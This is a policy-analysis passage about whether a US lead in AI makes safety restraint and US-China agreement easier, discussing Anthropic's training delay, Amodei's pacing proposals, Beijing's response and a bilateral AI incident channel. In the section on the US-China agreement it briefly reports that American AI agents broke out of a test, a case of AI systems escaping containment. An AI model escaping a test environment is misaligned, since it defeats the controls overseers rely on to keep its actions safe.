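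In 2025 Amodei wanted to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety. He later wanted to slow down without giving up any of the lead, so China would have to slow down too. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year's slowdown by American companies alone would use up all of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also bars each new frontier model for 14 days from helping to develop its successors, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a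 wait of 60 to 90 days.

This comes closer to what supporters of a lead promised than the summer's pauses did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But Amodei also says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same delay could erase half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. Anthropic was either willing to take that risk or thought it was small.

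There are other explanations for Anthropic's delay of more than a month. Its stock market prospectus in October described the delay as protection against theft of the model, and critics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that the company missed a deadline and then presented the delay as a precaution. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn of Anthropic told CNBC. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

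Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so one company's delay did not slow the field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that leading companies should set the pace at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei thinks responsible practices spread better from the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

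The government did take up one of his proposals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump had by then dismissed the idea of slowing down, but he accepted more outside scrutiny of American laboratories as long as it did not slow their work.

### Talking to China while racing it

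Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in 2025 that American race talk had already made work harder for some Chinese safety advocates. Beijing responded coldly to Amodei's September essay, although he had asked for cooperation. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions". Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked it.

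Chinese officials had reasons to dislike the essay besides its tone. Their companies want the chips, and days earlier American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. But Amodei had given them an easy way to dismiss his proposal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the computing power needed for frontier work. Supporters of controls have not given a detailed answer.

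Twelve days after Guo spoke, the Chinese government confirmed an agreement with Washington on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical accounts that the two governments published. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins." The race framing evidently does not rule out such talks, even when the president uses it himself.

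An American lead does not obviously explain the agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the agreement as part of an eight-point package that included $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts and a trade council, so Beijing may have accepted it to get the rest. Both governments had also just seen American AI agents break out of a test, which may have given them another reason to agree. The timing fits poorly with the claim that a lead makes agreement easier. The two countries got less from their first AI dialogue in 2024, when the American lead was probably larger, than they did in 2026.

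Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had argued the opposite, that China's progress in narrowing the lead made collaboration the rational American response. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, defends the older view. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thinks September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

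McGuire may be right about ambitious agreements, since a government that hopes to win in two years has little reason to accept a limit now. But he assumes that China would give up on catching up if the gap grew, and Chinese officials have spent heavily on chips because they want to close it. America's lead in AI is also only one source of leverage. China can withhold the rare earths that American manufacturers of missiles and drones need, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that America's AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components.

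The incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules, which the race framing has made harder to adopt. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chan suggested a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident, shutting down a hospital. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but there is no comparable federal law. A senator who opposes reporting rules because they might help China would therefore also weaken an agreement with China that Trump has signed.

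In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Eight days later he announced the oral understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions. Neither government appears to have published detailed rules for the incident channel.

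A limit on speed would be much harder to agree on. Amodei compares his proposed limit on AI systems that improve themselves to SALT, the Cold War talks that capped US and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express columnist objects that satellites could count missile silos, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The test ban treaty of 1963 is his better comparison. It banned explosions that could be detected from a distance but not those underground. A first agreement with China might likewise cover incidents, which often leave traces in other people's computers, but not the pace of research.

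### Evidence that a lead caused restraint

The companies' records could be better evidence than their announcements of whether a lead makes restraint easier. Anthropic now carries out a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, and its February policy requires it to consider whether it has a significant lead before deciding to pause. If it published that judgement each time, outsiders could see whether the lead changed the decision. The evaluators now working inside the company could check that it did not write the explanation after making the decision.

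Researchers could also record, for each model that a company held back, how far the company was ahead of its nearest American and Chinese rivals, how dangerous the model looked in tests, and how long the company waited. If leads make companies more cautious, those that are further ahead should wait longer over similar dangers. Mythos fits that pattern, since Anthropic held it back for about two months when it believed it had a lead of several months. But Mythos was also unusually dangerous, and a handful of cases cannot show whether the lead or the danger caused the delay. A company that shortened its tests because a rival had caught up would be better evidence.

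The American restrictions on remote access to chips, imposed in November, may test whether a lead makes restraint and agreement with China easier. If the restrictions work, the American lead should widen during 2027. If supporters of a lead are right, American laboratories should then spend more time on safety without a new incident prompting them, and Beijing should offer more in the dialogue than it did in September. If Beijing instead makes access to chips a condition of further talks, Washington will have to say what it would accept in return.
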